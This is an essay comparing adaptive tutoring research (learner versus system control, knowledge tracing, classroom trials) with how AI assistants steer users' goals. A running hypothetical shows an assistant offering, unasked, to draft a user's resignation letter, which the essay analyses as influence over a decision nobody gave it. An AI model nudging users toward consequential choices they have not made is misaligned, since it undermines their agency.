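# How AI assistants steer their users' goals, and what research on adaptive tutoring shows about it

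## Tutors, assistants and the decisions they make for their users

An adaptive tutor is teaching software that adjusts its tasks or its help to an estimate of what the learner knows. Researchers also call it an intelligent tutoring system, and such systems date back to the late 1960s. An assistant is a general AI model, chat-based or acting on the user's behalf, whose stated job is to serve the user's own goals. Both affect what a person does next. Education researchers have long compared tutors that pick the learner's next task with tutors that let the learner choose, and this work is relevant to the newer question of how far assistants change their users' goals.

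Algebra tutors and AI assistants both affect what their users do next, but a school installs a tutor to choose problems, and everyone in the classroom knows that. When a ninth-grader finishes an equation, the tutor updates its estimate of her skills and picks her next problem. An assistant can influence a decision that nobody gave it the job of making, such as whether a user quits his job. A man might tell an assistant that his manager has passed him over for promotion again, and ask how much notice people in his position usually have to give. The assistant explains notice periods and then offers to draft his resignation letter, although he hasn't said he is resigning.

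### Who chooses the next task

Task sequencing means deciding which task a person does next. In *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems*, VanLehn describes tutors as running two loops. The inner loop runs once per step, such as a single line of an equation, and gives hints and feedback on it. The outer loop runs once per task, which usually takes between several minutes and an hour, and mainly picks the next task. The order of tasks can affect how much people learn, so designers have put much thought into the outer loop.

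VanLehn lists four ways to select a student's next task. Andes, a physics homework tutor, lets the student pick from a menu. AutoTutor, which discusses physics questions in ordinary language, follows a fixed sequence. Sherlock, which trains Air Force technicians to find faults in electronic equipment, assigns tasks from one unit until the trainee reaches mastery. (In tutors generally, a learner reaches mastery of a skill when the estimated probability that she has it passes a set threshold, often 95%.) The Algebra Cognitive Tutor, like the ninth-grader's tutor, keeps a separate estimate for each skill and chooses problems that use the skills the student lacks. It might choose a problem that calls for many skills she already has and just two that she doesn't.

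These designs differ in who chooses the next task. The learner does under learner control, and the system does under system control. Shared control divides the choice, usually with the system narrowing the options and the learner picking one. *Towards a personalized task selection model with shared instructional control* (Corbalan, Kester and Van Merriënboer, 2006) describes a model in which the software preselects tasks from a database, based on the learner's past performance and mental effort, and the learner picks from that subset. The learner's control depends on the size of the subset, ranging from none if it contains one task to full control if it contains the whole database.

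Courses can mix the settings. VanLehn gives the example of a tutor that lets students choose a chapter, makes them take its sections in order, and then assigns problems until they have mastered each section. Someone also has to decide how much choice to give learners, who may have no say in this even when they get many options. Corbalan and colleagues base the decision on the learner's record, so that novices choose from small sets and more experienced learners from larger ones. Brod and Kucirkova propose something similar for children's educational software, a loop that adapts the level of agency by balancing free choice of content against assigning the best content.

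Compliance is the share of a system's suggestions that the user carries out. It's only informative when the user could have declined. If a tutor locks the sequence, for example, the student complies with every suggestion because there is no other option.

The man can type any request he likes, so an assistant looks like learner control at its most extreme. The offer of a letter complicates this, because it is the only option written out for him.

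### Goals, preferences and beliefs

A goal is what someone is trying to achieve, a preference is what they would choose, and a belief is what they take to be true. The man's goal may be to get promoted or to work for someone who respects him. He may prefer staying on his current team to starting over elsewhere. He also believes, perhaps wrongly, that this manager will never promote him.

Any one of these can change without the others. If the assistant remarks that people who miss out twice rarely advance in the same firm, his belief may grow stronger and he may no longer prefer to stay, while his goal remains the same. A finished letter might change none of the three and still change what he does, because it makes quitting less work.

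Steering means changing what a user pursues, prefers or believes, whether or not anyone intended it. The definition is broad and doesn't imply blame. A good algebra lesson steers a student because it changes what she believes about equations, and a correct answer about notice periods steers the user who asked in the same way.

Steering and compliance can also occur without each other. If the man made up his mind a week ago and accepts the draft, he has complied, but the offer hasn't changed what he was going to do. If he turns the draft down but then spends the evening thinking, for the first time, about leaving, the offer has steered him, even though a count of accepted suggestions wouldn't include it.

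To show that something went wrong, then, one has to know both that the user changed and whose decision the change was.

### The Agency Allocation Framework

Borchers, Viberg and Kizilcec (2026), in *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?*, offer a way to set that out. They object that researchers in their field tend to infer learners' agency from engagement, such as clicks, persistence and completed units. A student can be very busy and still have little control over what she is doing or why. They tie agency to authority over particular decisions, meaning who can initiate, veto or override an action. Their Agency Allocation Framework has five steps, and they want researchers to write down their answers in advance, much as experimenters preregister a study. Their example is a student who gets stuck on a problem. The steps also fit the two cases here, though not equally well.

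The first step is to identify the decision. This is easy for the tutor, which decides what problem comes next. For the assistant, the decision could be at least two things, whether the man gets a draft or whether he resigns. The offer is nominally about the draft, but an analyst who considers only the draft will see a small convenience the man was free to refuse, and will miss the more important decision about whether he resigns.

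The second step is to identify who holds authority, and Borchers and colleagues warn against looking for a single decision-maker. Institutions set requirements, platforms turn them into interfaces, algorithms rank the options, and teachers may approve or override the results. In the algebra class, the software initiates. The student can't veto the problem, though she can ask for hints, guess until something works, or stop trying. With the assistant, the man can still veto and override, but the software took the initiative by raising the subject of a letter.

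*The Paradox of Agency-Preserving AI* (Fan, Wong and colleagues, 2026) applies the framework to students working with ChatGPT. It uses a distinction from earlier research on dialogue, between leading a conversation and leading the task that the conversation is about. An assistant that ends its reply with an offer is leading the conversation. If the man types "sure", it has also led the task, which is now his resignation. The paper also divides the user's authority into task agency (the direction and order of the work), cognitive agency (which parts of the thinking to do oneself) and interaction agency (when and how the AI takes part). The man might want to give up some cognitive agency but keep all of his task agency. He might be glad to have someone else word the letter, as long as he decides whether there will be one.

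The third step covers what Borchers and colleagues call choice architecture: defaults and recommended paths, constraints, timing, friction, and how openly the system gives its reasons. The tutor shows one problem and no alternatives. The assistant makes one offer while the man is angry, and he can accept it with one word. He could also ask for help preparing a conversation with his manager, look for a transfer, or wait a day before deciding, but he has to think of those options himself. Borchers and colleagues make the same point about tutors, where a student who is stuck sees a hint button but no suggestion to take a break or ask a teacher.

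An assistant has no formal authority over whether a user resigns, so it can affect the outcome only through timing, wording and how easy it makes each option. Borchers and colleagues allow for this kind of influence when they write that a prominent hint button, or hints that appear by default after repeated errors, shifts "effective control" toward accepting help. The gap between formal authority and effective control is fairly narrow in a tutor that openly assigns the work, but it can account for nearly all of an assistant's influence.

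In the fourth step, researchers state what counts as evidence about the decision, what they can't observe, and who is accountable for the result. A tutor's logs record answers, errors, hint requests and response times. They don't show whether the student found the help intrusive or felt able to refuse it, and heavy use of hints could mean good support, dependence or gaming the system. The assistant's log leaves out more of the important evidence. It shows that the man said yes to a draft, but not whether he had already decided, whether he sent the letter, or how things turned out.

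It is unclear who is accountable in either case, but the student at least has a teacher who will see her grades. The nearest equivalent for an assistant is the developer's published account of how the model should behave, which only states what the developer intends. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes the values and behavior the company wants from its Claude models, acknowledges that Claude's behavior "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals".

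The last step is to set the period over which to judge results, and to count what a person gives up along the way and whether they can reverse course. Borchers and colleagues worry that a tutor can look successful on each task (fewer errors, faster completion) while the student gets less practice at judging when she needs help. Similarly, the offer to the man may seem helpful during the conversation but six months later look like the moment he talked himself out of a job he could have fixed. A badly chosen algebra problem wastes a few minutes, whereas an employee who has sent a resignation letter may not be able to take it back.

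*Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?* is a position paper with one worked example. Its framework doesn't produce a score, and Borchers and colleagues leave validation to later work. They also set aside the deeper ethical questions about power and inequality. The framework helps show where authority lies, but whether it should lie there is a separate question. For assistants, answering that question starts with the mandate their developers give them.

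### Where the comparison is weak

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, revises the company's public description of how its models should behave. The revised Spec calls the model GPT instead of "the assistant" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*), but the role it describes is still an assistant's. That role is founded on "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them" (quoted in Newsroom America, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*). Users direct the work within limits that OpenAI and application developers set. The Spec also lists human agency among its values, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

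That would seem to leave the resignation entirely to the man. But OpenAI also wants its models to go beyond their instructions and use judgment about what people intend, and the revised Spec has a new subsection on using conversations and memories as evidence of that intent. An unrequested offer to draft a letter is roughly what to expect from a model that does this and guesses slightly wrong. Some assistants now go further and act without any prompt. A tutoring system also guesses, but about what the student knows; what she is supposed to learn was settled before she logged on.

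Students who use a tutoring system can usually still turn to the people who set their learning goals. Of the six tutors that VanLehn uses as illustrations, all but Sherlock are designed for students who also have an instructor, a textbook and perhaps other resources. High school classes typically use the Algebra Cognitive Tutor two days a week and spend the other three on group work, projects and other activities without it. An AI assistant's user may have friends, a union or a lawyer to turn to, but nothing about using an assistant guarantees this.

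A tutor also has an answer key. *Regulative Loops, Step Loops and Task Loops* (VanLehn, 2016) generalizes the two loops into one, in which the software repeatedly compares the student's performance with a "gold standard" and advises on how to get closer to it. There is no gold standard for whether to leave a job. A researcher can test the algebra class at the end of term to see whether the tutor's choices served the objective. For the assistant, the researcher can count accepted offers or ask users whether they are satisfied, but can't tell from either whether the man should have resigned.

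The answer key deserves only limited weight, though, because people choose it and sometimes disagree about it. VanLehn treats a step as incorrect only relative to the tutor's current objectives. Instructors at two Air Force bases disagreed about which of Sherlock's troubleshooting steps were correct, because one base placed more value on time and the other on the cost of spare parts. Sherlock's messages therefore avoid calling an action wrong, and instead list its savings and drawbacks and add that some experts would do something else. An assistant could discuss resignation in much the same way.

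The usual case for system control, which rests on what learners don't know, is also weaker for assistants. Corbalan and colleagues argue that novices left to choose for themselves may miss information they need. An adult asking about his job may well know little about employment law, but he may have settled years ago what he wants from work. The tutoring comparison is stronger when the user lacks some knowledge and wants it than when the question is what he should aim for.

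A tutor can also lock its sequence so that the student must finish one task before starting the next. An assistant that only talks can't compel its user this way, and the man can close the window. Studies of locked sequences are therefore of little use for understanding how assistants influence people. Tutors that recommend a task and let the learner refuse it are a closer comparison, but even these choose from problems that people have mostly written in advance. VanLehn estimates that a semester-long course may need 500 problems, but a teacher could still read them all before term. The assistant wrote its offer on the spot, so no one had read it before the man did.

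## Whether the tutor or the learner chooses the next task better

Anyone who picks a student's next problem needs some idea of what she already knows. Under system control, the tutor estimates this from her answers, while under learner control she relies on her own sense of what she has understood. Who chooses better depends partly on which estimate is more accurate. It also depends on what the chooser does with the estimate, since a student may know that fractions are her weak point and still pick something easier.

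### How a tutor estimates what a student knows

Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Corbett and Anderson published in 1994, is a popular way for a tutor to estimate what a student knows. It treats each skill as either learned or not learned. The tutor can't observe which, so it estimates the probability that the student has learned the skill and updates it after each answer.

The revisions depend on four numbers. The prior is the probability that she had the skill before the first problem. The learning rate, t, is the chance that she learns the skill while working on a problem, if she didn't already have it. The guess rate, g, is the chance that a student without the skill answers correctly anyway. The slip rate, s, is the chance that a student with the skill answers incorrectly.

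Suppose the current probability is p and she answers correctly. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g)

The part before the slash is the probability that she has the skill and didn't slip. The part after it adds the other route to a correct answer, which is to lack the skill and guess. If she answers incorrectly, the formula is

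ps / (ps + (1 − p)(1 − g))

because a wrong answer comes either from a slip or from a student who lacks the skill and guesses badly. The tutor then allows for what she may have learned from the problem itself. If the first step gave q, the new estimate is

q + (1 − q)t

The ninth-grader has a prior of 0.25, a learning rate of 0.22, a guess rate of 0.2 and a slip rate of 0.1. Her first correct answer raises the estimated probability that she knows the skill to 0.225 / (0.225 + 0.15) = 0.6, and allowing for learning raises it to 0.688. Two more correct answers take it past the usual mastery threshold of 0.95.

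| Correct answer | Estimate before | After the answer | After allowing for learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.250 | 0.600 | 0.688 |
| Second | 0.688 | 0.908 | 0.929 |
| Third | 0.929 | 0.983 | 0.987 |

If she had got the third problem wrong, the estimate would have dropped from 0.93 to 0.70, and she would have needed two more correct answers to pass.

The number of correct answers the ninth-grader needs depends heavily on the tutor's settings. With true-or-false questions, where the guess rate would be 0.5, she would need five in a row instead of three. The order of the two steps also matters. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues simulated a version that allows for learning before it takes the answer into account. With the ninth-grader's numbers, that order would let her pass after two correct answers. Whether she has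 "mastered" the skill therefore depends partly on choices someone made when setting up the tutor, so if she disagrees with it about whether she is ready to move on, she may be right.

The method also leaves out everything except whether answers are right or wrong, and the formulas above have no term for forgetting. A student who passes the threshold in October still counts as having the skill in May, unless the tutor happens to test her on it again.

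### Atkinson's vocabulary experiment

*Optimizing the Learning of a Second-Language Vocabulary* (Atkinson, 1972) compared learners' own choices with those of a model that allows for forgetting. The participants were 120 Stanford undergraduates who knew no German. They had one session of about two hours to learn 84 German nouns and were tested on all of them a week later.

The nouns came in seven lists of 12, which a projector showed on the wall in rotation. Each time a list appeared, the student looked at it for about ten seconds, tried to translate one of its words, and then saw the correct answer. There were 336 of these trials, an average of four per word. Atkinson asked the students not to rehearse during the following week, and they later said they had made no special effort to.

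The four groups of 30 differed only in how the next word was chosen. For one group, a computer went through the words in random order. In another, the students picked each word themselves. Atkinson had told these students to try to master the whole set and advised them to practice words they didn't know. For the other two groups, the computer picked words using a mathematical model of learning.

In this model, each word is permanent, temporary or unknown for each student. The student can translate permanent and temporary words but not unknown ones. Practicing a word can move it from unknown to temporary, or from either of those states to permanent. When the student makes an error on another word, learning that word can interfere with a temporary word and make it unknown again. This interference doesn't affect permanent words.

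Atkinson assumed that only permanent words would survive the week, so the aim was to have as many of them as possible by the end of the session. For each of the 12 words on display, the computer worked out the chance that practice would make it permanent right then:

(probability that it is temporary) × x + (probability that it is unknown) × y

Here x is the chance that one round of practice makes a temporary word permanent, and y is the chance that it makes an unknown word permanent. The computer chose the word with the highest total. Words that the student almost certainly knew for good scored close to zero and stopped coming up. The computer planned only one step ahead, because planning the whole session would have taken too long even on a large computer of the time. Simulations suggested that this made the results only slightly worse.

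The two model-based groups differed only in the model used. The cruder model treated all words as equally hard and used a single set of five parameters. The more detailed one had five parameters for each word, 420 in all, which Atkinson estimated from a pilot study with the same words. Neither model allowed for some students learning faster than others.

| How the next word was chosen | Recall after one week | Rank by correct answers during the session |
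|---|---|---|
| Random order | .38 | 1st |
| Learner's choice | .58 | 3rd |
| Model with all words equally hard | .54 | 2nd |
| Model with word-by-word difficulty | .79 | 4th |

The students who chose for themselves remembered roughly 49 words, about as many as those taught with the cruder model (45) but clearly fewer than those taught with the detailed model (about 66). Both models tracked each student's answers, but the detailed one also used data on how hard other students had found each word, which the students choosing for themselves could not have known. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people misjudge what they know, because these students may have judged it quite well and only lacked the difficulty data. Atkinson had no group that saw this data and then chose for itself, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

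However, the learners were Stanford students who had instructions to concentrate on words they didn't know. Students without that advice might have gone back to familiar words and done worse.

The four methods' ranking during the session was the exact reverse of their ranking a week later. The detailed model kept presenting words that students hadn't learned yet, so they made many mistakes. With random order, students kept seeing words they already knew, so they got more right but learned less. Anyone judging by the session alone would have picked the worst method, and judging an assistant by a single conversation carries the same risk.

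Atkinson also set everyone the same goal, the highest possible score on the delayed test, so the experiment did not test whether a computer could choose better goals than the students would.

### The average effect of learner control

Atkinson tested one task on one group of students. Later researchers have used meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments into an average effect. They usually express the effect in standard deviations, dividing the gap between two groups' average scores by the typical spread of scores. By convention, an effect of 0.2 or less is small.

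In *Learner-Control Effects*, Niemiec, Sikorski and Walberg (1996) combined 24 studies of computer-assisted instruction and found that learner control had a "small and negative" average effect. They concluded that the average student would be slightly better off without it. *A Meta-Analysis of Learner Control In Computer-Based Learning Environments*, a dissertation on studies that mostly used Apple II computers, reports an average effect of −0.04, which is effectively zero.

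*Updated Meta-Analysis of Learner Control Within Educational Technology* (Karich, Burns and Maki, 2014) covered 18 studies published from 1996 to 2012 that met its criteria, with 3,618 learners and 29 separate effects. The average effect of learner control was 0.05, which is not statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could easily have produced it. According to *Review Casts Doubt on Importance of Learner Control in Computerized Instruction* (Kurtz, 2014), Karich and colleagues had thought that technological advances since 1996 might lead to a different conclusion. They instead argued that learner control could probably be ruled out as the reason educational technology helps students.

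The result is similar without computers. Hauk and Gröschner (2022), in *How effective is learner-controlled instruction under classroom conditions?*, reviewed 20 studies in ordinary school and university classrooms. They had too few comparable studies to calculate a pooled average, so they reported medians. The median effect of learner control was +0.04 for learning (19 effects) and +0.18 for motivation (33 effects). Individual effects on learning ranged widely, from −1.54 to +0.32.

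In web-based training for adults, giving learners more control had an average effect of −0.03 on knowledge, based on 60 effects. The average for skills, such as carrying out a procedure, was 0.18, but this comes from only 18 effects. Adults with more control did not rate their training more highly, so people may not always enjoy having more choices.

These findings are not a reason to take choice away from students. If learner control does not reduce learning on average, a school that values independence can offer it without expecting lower scores. The averages also do not support the idea that students learn more simply because they are in charge.

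### How opposite effects can cancel out

An average near zero could mean that control makes no difference to anyone, or that it helps some learners about as much as it harms others. Atkinson's figures show how easily such effects can cancel out. Students who chose their own words recalled 20 percentage points more than the random group, 4 more than the group with the cruder model, and 21 fewer than the group with the detailed one. These differences average one percentage point, even though two of the three are large.

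Whether learners choose tasks better than the system thus depends strongly on how the system chooses. It may use a fixed sequence, a random one or a carefully tested model, and there is little reason to expect the same answer for all three.

Whether learners should choose also depends on how much they already know. Clearinghouse Unterricht's *Ist Lernsoftware wirklich effektiver, wenn SchülerInnen den Lernprozess selbst in die Hand nehmen?* (2017), a German summary for teachers of Karich and colleagues' work, describes an experiment by Kopcha and Sullivan with fifth- and sixth-graders who were practicing adding and subtracting integers. One version of the software let them skip examples and exercises, and the other did not. Kopcha and Sullivan also asked the children which kind of control they preferred. Children who already knew more were better at judging which version would suit them,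 while those who knew less learned most when they couldn't skip anything.

This makes sense because the gap in knowledge that makes a child need an exercise can also keep her from noticing that she needs it. In *AI Instructional Agent Improves Student's Perceived Learner Control and Learning Outcome*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) summarize earlier research similarly, reporting that autonomy helps learners more when they have high prior knowledge or good study habits, and that too many options often overwhelm less prepared learners.

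Age is a much less reliable guide. Niemiec and colleagues cite several reviews in which learner control worked less well with younger and less able students, and others suggesting that any student can benefit under the right conditions. Karich and colleagues, by contrast, found slightly better results in schools than in colleges. Hauk and Gröschner report median effects of −0.42 in primary schools, +0.15 in secondary schools and +0.08 in universities, but the primary figure comes from four effects and the secondary figure from three, which are too few to be a sound basis for a policy for ten-year-olds.

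Much also depends on what the learner controls. Karich and colleagues counted software as learner-controlled if students could decide at least one thing from a list that included the pace, the order, and the number and type of exercises. A student who can pause a video and one who can skip half the course therefore fall into the same category. Pausing gives a student as much time as she needs with the same material, but skipping changes what she studies and is only a good idea if she is right about what she can do without.

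Research on web-based training separates these kinds of control more carefully. Adults who could skip material did moderately better on tests of knowledge and skill than those who couldn't. Control over the order, which is closest to choosing the next task, made almost no difference. The effect of controlling the pace is hard to isolate because nearly all web courses let people read at their own speed, including those that researchers treat as having no learner control. Almost every experiment also gives learners several kinds of control at once, so even the result for skipping may partly reflect the other kinds.

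In Hauk and Gröschner's classrooms, the median effect on learning was +0.17 when students chose the content and −0.14 when they chose the methods, such as which activities or materials to use. Their text also gives a median of +0.47 for control over organization, such as where to work and with whom, but this is probably a mistake, because the three effects in their table are +0.09, +0.08 and −0.62.

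Even the type of test can reverse the result. In one of the reviewed university experiments, by Flowerday and colleagues, students with a choice did somewhat better on multiple-choice questions about a text (+0.20) but much worse on essays about it (−0.64). The same 98 students took both tests, and averaging the two scores would hide these opposite effects.

Clearinghouse Unterricht criticizes Karich and colleagues for not testing how much the true effect varied between studies. Such a test might not have been conclusive, because there were so few studies of each type of control. Still, their average of 0.05 could reflect either small effects everywhere or large effects in opposite directions.

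Hannafin and Sullivan (1995) found a clear advantage for learner control in *Learner control in full and lean CAI programs*. They taught geometry by computer to 274 high- and low-ability students in grades 9 and 10. Students who controlled the program scored significantly higher on the final test and liked the program better. They also spent significantly more time in it, which could fully explain their higher scores. If having a choice keeps students working longer, that is a real benefit, but it doesn't show that they chose well.

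The students' choices also depended on the software. Hannafin and Sullivan made a full version and a lean version of the program, and students with the full one viewed many more optional screens. Students appeared to "trust" whichever version they had. Among those with the lean version, high-ability students opened more optional screens than low-ability students, which suggests that the high-ability students noticed what was missing. Although all the students nominally controlled how much they studied, the program's design considerably influenced the amount.

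### The Taipei trial

Chung and colleagues ran a recent and much larger trial of system control in ten Taipei high schools from January to June 2025. Students took a Python course with recorded lectures, practice problems and a chatbot instructed not to give answers away. Both groups had the same lectures and chatbot and took the modules in the same order. One randomly chosen group worked through each module's practice problems in a fixed sequence from easy to hard. For the other group, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each new problem.

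Ordinary knowledge tracing would have worked badly here. Students had to solve each problem before moving on, so every problem ended in a correct answer. Their first attempts nearly always failed, often because of a minor syntax error. Chung and colleagues instead estimated how many serious attempts a student needed. They used a language model to count these from the student's submissions, ignoring changes such as spacing or corrected typos.

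The algorithm describes each student with three quantities: how many attempts she needs at the start of a module, how many she would still need after long practice, and how quickly she moves from the first number to the second. After each problem, the gap between her current level and her long-run level shrinks according to

new gap = old gap × e^(−v(1.2 + d))

where v is her learning speed and d is the difficulty of the problem, from 0 for easy to 3 for very hard. Imagine a student who starts at six attempts, would eventually need two, and has a learning speed of 0.3. Her gap is 4. One easy problem reduces it to about 2.8 and a second to about 1.9, while a single very hard problem would have reduced it to 1.1. The equation assumes that people learn more from harder problems; it doesn't establish that they do.

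The student's true values are unknown, so the software starts with many possible sets taken from earlier students. It weights these sets at first according to whether a separate model predicts that she is a fast or a slow learner. After each problem, it shifts weight toward the sets that best fit the number of attempts she made.

The algorithm chooses the next difficulty by simulating the following ten problems 50 times for each of the four levels and picking the level with the highest expected reward. The reward is greatest when the difficulty matches a schedule the researchers wrote by hand, which gives a student easy problems until she has closed 40% of her gap, medium ones until 60%, hard ones until 80%, and very hard ones after that. The algorithm therefore applies the researchers' views on pacing to each student. The reward doesn't include exam scores, so the final exam is a useful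 check on whether those views were right.

Students had two hours to take that exam on paper, without devices. The adaptive group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than the fixed-order group, after adjustment for school, grade and student background. The difference is about 3.5 points out of 100, and the fixed-order group averaged roughly 32. The data are compatible with a wide range of differences, from about 0.02 to 0.28 standard deviations. Chung and colleagues say that 0.15 may equal six to nine months of schooling, using estimates that students in strong school systems gain 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations a year. That seems a strong claim to base on a 3.5-point difference on an introductory Python exam.

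The gain was larger for beginners, at 0.215, and practically zero for students who already had some skill in Python. The difference narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance, so it is suggestive at best, but it fits Kopcha and Sullivan's finding that children who knew less learned most when the software didn't let them skip.

The result also depends on which students the analysis includes. The program enrolled 1,047 students, and the main analysis covers 770. Chung and colleagues left out 94 who dropped out or missed the exam, and 29 from one classroom whom proctors had flagged for cheating after a misunderstanding about the rules. They had planned for both exclusions in advance. They also left out 154 seniors on an accelerated schedule, because technical delays kept the algorithm from running for about the first half of the seniors' course.

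Excluding the seniors was sensible, since they didn't get the full treatment. But with them included, the effect falls to about 0.115 and is no longer significant at the 5% level. The two groups lost almost the same share of students to exclusions, 26.7% and 26.2%, so there is no sign that the exclusions favored either group. The trial is decent evidence that adaptive order helps a little, and a second trial without the delays would make that evidence much stronger.

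The reason the algorithm helped is less certain. Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but the adaptive group spent more time on them and made more attempts. This extra effort accounts for nearly the entire gain in Chung and colleagues' statistical analysis. They acknowledge that students weren't randomly assigned to work harder, so something else might explain both the effort and the scores. The adaptive group also got harder problems on average. Chung and colleagues argue that difficulty alone doesn't explain the result, but their analysis of this covers only 28 students from a pilot study.

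In Hannafin and Sullivan's experiment, the group with learner control learned more, and it too had spent more time. Keeping students working at something useful may matter most, and either kind of control can do that.

The Taipei trial can't show whether students would have chosen better or worse than the algorithm, because the software assigned every problem in both groups. Chung and colleagues compared a flexible form of system control with a rigid one. To test learner control, they would have needed a third group that picked its own problems, like the one Atkinson had, and perhaps a fourth that picked from a few problems the algorithm had selected.

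### Other trials of adaptive sequencing

Chung and colleagues' algorithm is a form of reinforcement learning, a family of methods for finding the choices that bring the most reward over time. *Where's the Reward?* (Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill, 2019) reviews attempts since the 1960s to use these methods to put lessons in the best order. *Optimizing Representations and Policies for Question Sequencing using Reinforcement Learning* cites that review as showing positive results for systems that build theories of learning into their model of the student. Atkinson's detailed model, which made assumptions about temporary memory and interference, was an early example.

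Experiments with adaptive teaching have had mixed results. Chung and colleagues list 31 earlier results, mostly in mathematics and science. By their count, 14 show a significant benefit, 12 show none, and the other five are mixed, or positive only for some students or under some conditions.

Some of the successes are also easier to achieve than they sound. Twelve of the 31 results compare the algorithm, at least in part, with random order, which Atkinson's students beat by a wide margin without an algorithm. In other experiments, the schools that got the software also got teacher training or a new curriculum, so the order of tasks may have contributed little to the improvement.

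Only one entry in the list uses self-directed learners as its comparison. *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities* describes that study, a linear algebra course for 1,987 Amazon employees. Chung and colleagues record the result as a significant improvement in test scores. The paper makes the broader claim that the algorithm "performed favorably" against two other strategies on learning gains, number of assignments and dropout taken together. A course could do well on that combined standard without increasing learning if people learned the same amount from fewer assignments, which might be the better result for employees with other work to do.

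## Letting the learner choose from tasks the system has selected

The students in the Taipei trial got one problem at a time and could not choose which. Other researchers have tested a form of shared control in which the software selects tasks by difficulty and the learner chooses among them. The researchers hoped that learners would get suitable tasks and work harder on them because they had a choice.

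### How the software makes the short list

In *Selecting Learning Tasks*, Corbalan, Kester and Van Merriënboer (2008) describe a program that applies their earlier model of shared control. The program teaches dietetics, in particular how food and exercise affect body weight. Its tasks have five levels of difficulty, each with five levels of support. Support ranges from a worked example that gives every step and the reason for it (level 1) to a problem the learner solves without help (level 5).

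After each task, the software estimates her competence. Six multiple-choice questions count for 60% of the score. The other 40% depends on how many of the necessary windows she opened in a body-weight simulator. If she answers four questions correctly and opens half of the windows, she gets

0.6 × 66.7 + 0.4 × 50 = 60

out of 100. The software then averages this with her score on the previous task, giving the latest one 70% of the weight. If she got 40 last time, her competence is now 54.

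She also rates the effort that the task required, from 1 to 7. This matters because two learners with the same score may need different tasks if one of them found it much harder to get there. The software puts competence on a similar scale and subtracts the effort:

change in support level = competence − effort

A competence of 5 and an effort of 2 give +3. A learner who has just studied a worked example at level 2 would then move to level 5, where she gets no help. If her competence were 2 and her effort 5, she would move three levels toward more support. A few extra rules keep her from going back to easier work when she is doing well, or forward when she is struggling. She can only reach the next level of difficulty by solving a problem without help.

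The software has already set one level of difficulty and one level of support. It shows her the three tasks in its database that match, and she picks one. The tasks differ only in surface features, details that don't affect the solution, such as the age and habits of the person whose diet she will analyze.

### Whether the final choice improves learning

Corbalan and colleagues tested the program on 55 first-year health students in Dutch vocational education. For about half of them, the software adapted the tasks as described above. Each of the others got the tasks the software had selected for a partner in the adaptive group, whether or not they were suitable. Within each half, some students chose from three tasks and the rest got one. This made four groups of 12 to 15 students, so the researchers could separate the effect of suitable tasks from the effect of having a choice.

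They combined test scores with effort in two ways. Both formulas use standardized scores, which give a student's distance from the overall average in standard deviations:

efficiency = (test score − effort required) / √2

involvement = (test score + effort invested) / √2

"Effort required" is how hard the student found the tasks, and "effort invested" is how hard she says she tried to understand the material. Students took the test a week after the training.

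| Outcome | Effect of adapting the tasks | Effect of offering three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | Higher | Not significant |
| Efficiency | Higher | Not significant |
| Effort invested | Not significant | Higher |
| Involvement | Higher | Higher |
| Interest | Not significant | Not significant |

Students with adapted tasks averaged 13.6 out of 17 on the test, against 12.0 for the others. They also spent longer on the training, 130 minutes against 87. Corbalan and colleagues adjusted for the difference in time, but a statistical adjustment can't fully separate the benefit of better tasks from the benefit of more practice.

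The case for offering a choice is weaker. The paper's abstract describes the gain in involvement as "higher learning outcomes combined with more effort directly invested in learning", but the difference in test scores alone wasn't significant. The gain depends heavily on students' ratings of their own effort, which averaged 4.5 out of 7 with a choice and 4.1 without.

One possible reason for the disappointing result is that the three tasks were too similar for the choice to matter much. *Combining shared control with variability over surface features* (Corbalan, Kester and Van Merriënboer, 2009) examined this with 94 vocational students, who each solved 12 genetics problems. Again, some students chose from three problems and others got one. For half of the students, every new problem involved a different species and trait from the one before, so a question about the color of a plant's leaves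 might follow one about the length of a dog's coat. For the other half, the species and trait never changed. The software gave everyone the same types of genetic cross to practice.

On average, choosing had no effect on performance in training, test scores a week later or involvement. It made a difference only in combination with variety. Students who chose from varied problems scored 7.0 out of 12 on the test, while those who chose from near-identical ones scored 5.3, but the students with varied choices did no better than those who had no choice.

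Students who chose their own problems were also less confident that they could do them, at 4.5 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.0. Corbalan and colleagues suggest that choosing may make learners more insecure. (Their results section calls this an effect of variety, but the averages it gives are for choice.)

Long and Aleven (2014), in *Gamification of Joint Student/System Control over Problem Selection*, found much the same in American middle schools. They used Lynnette, a five-level tutor for linear equations. In four versions, the software decided when students had mastered a level, and the students chose the problems within that level. In a fifth version, the software chose everything. After five class periods, students who could choose and those who couldn't did not differ significantly in learning or enjoyment.

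A sixth group played DragonBox, a commercial algebra game. They enjoyed themselves significantly more than the students who used the tutor, but they were no better at solving equations at the end than at the start.

In each of these experiments, average test scores did not differ significantly between students who chose tasks from a list and students who were assigned tasks. The groups were small, so a modest effect in either direction could have gone undetected.

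### What learners do with the choice

Averages don't show whether individual learners choose sensibly. *Exploring shared control in upper primary school learners* (Kooi, Knoop-van Campen and colleagues, 2025) followed 98 Dutch fifth-graders through four math lessons on volume. Their software normally picks problems that a child has about a 75% chance of solving. The children could choose "easy" to raise this to 85% or "hard" to lower it to 65%, and a second tablet showed their progress toward goals they had set.

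Seventeen children never changed the difficulty setting. Another 13 changed it once or twice, mostly to hard, and 30 changed it nearly three times on average, mostly to easy. The remaining 38 changed it four or five times and used all the levels. The children who preferred easy problems had lower general math ability than those who preferred hard ones or switched often, so they may have been choosing reasonably and not just avoiding work.

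All four groups improved, and their gains didn't differ significantly. But one group had only 13 children, so this is weak evidence that every pattern worked equally well. Kooi and colleagues also had no group without the difficulty settings, so we can't tell from this study whether these children would have learned more if the software had decided everything.

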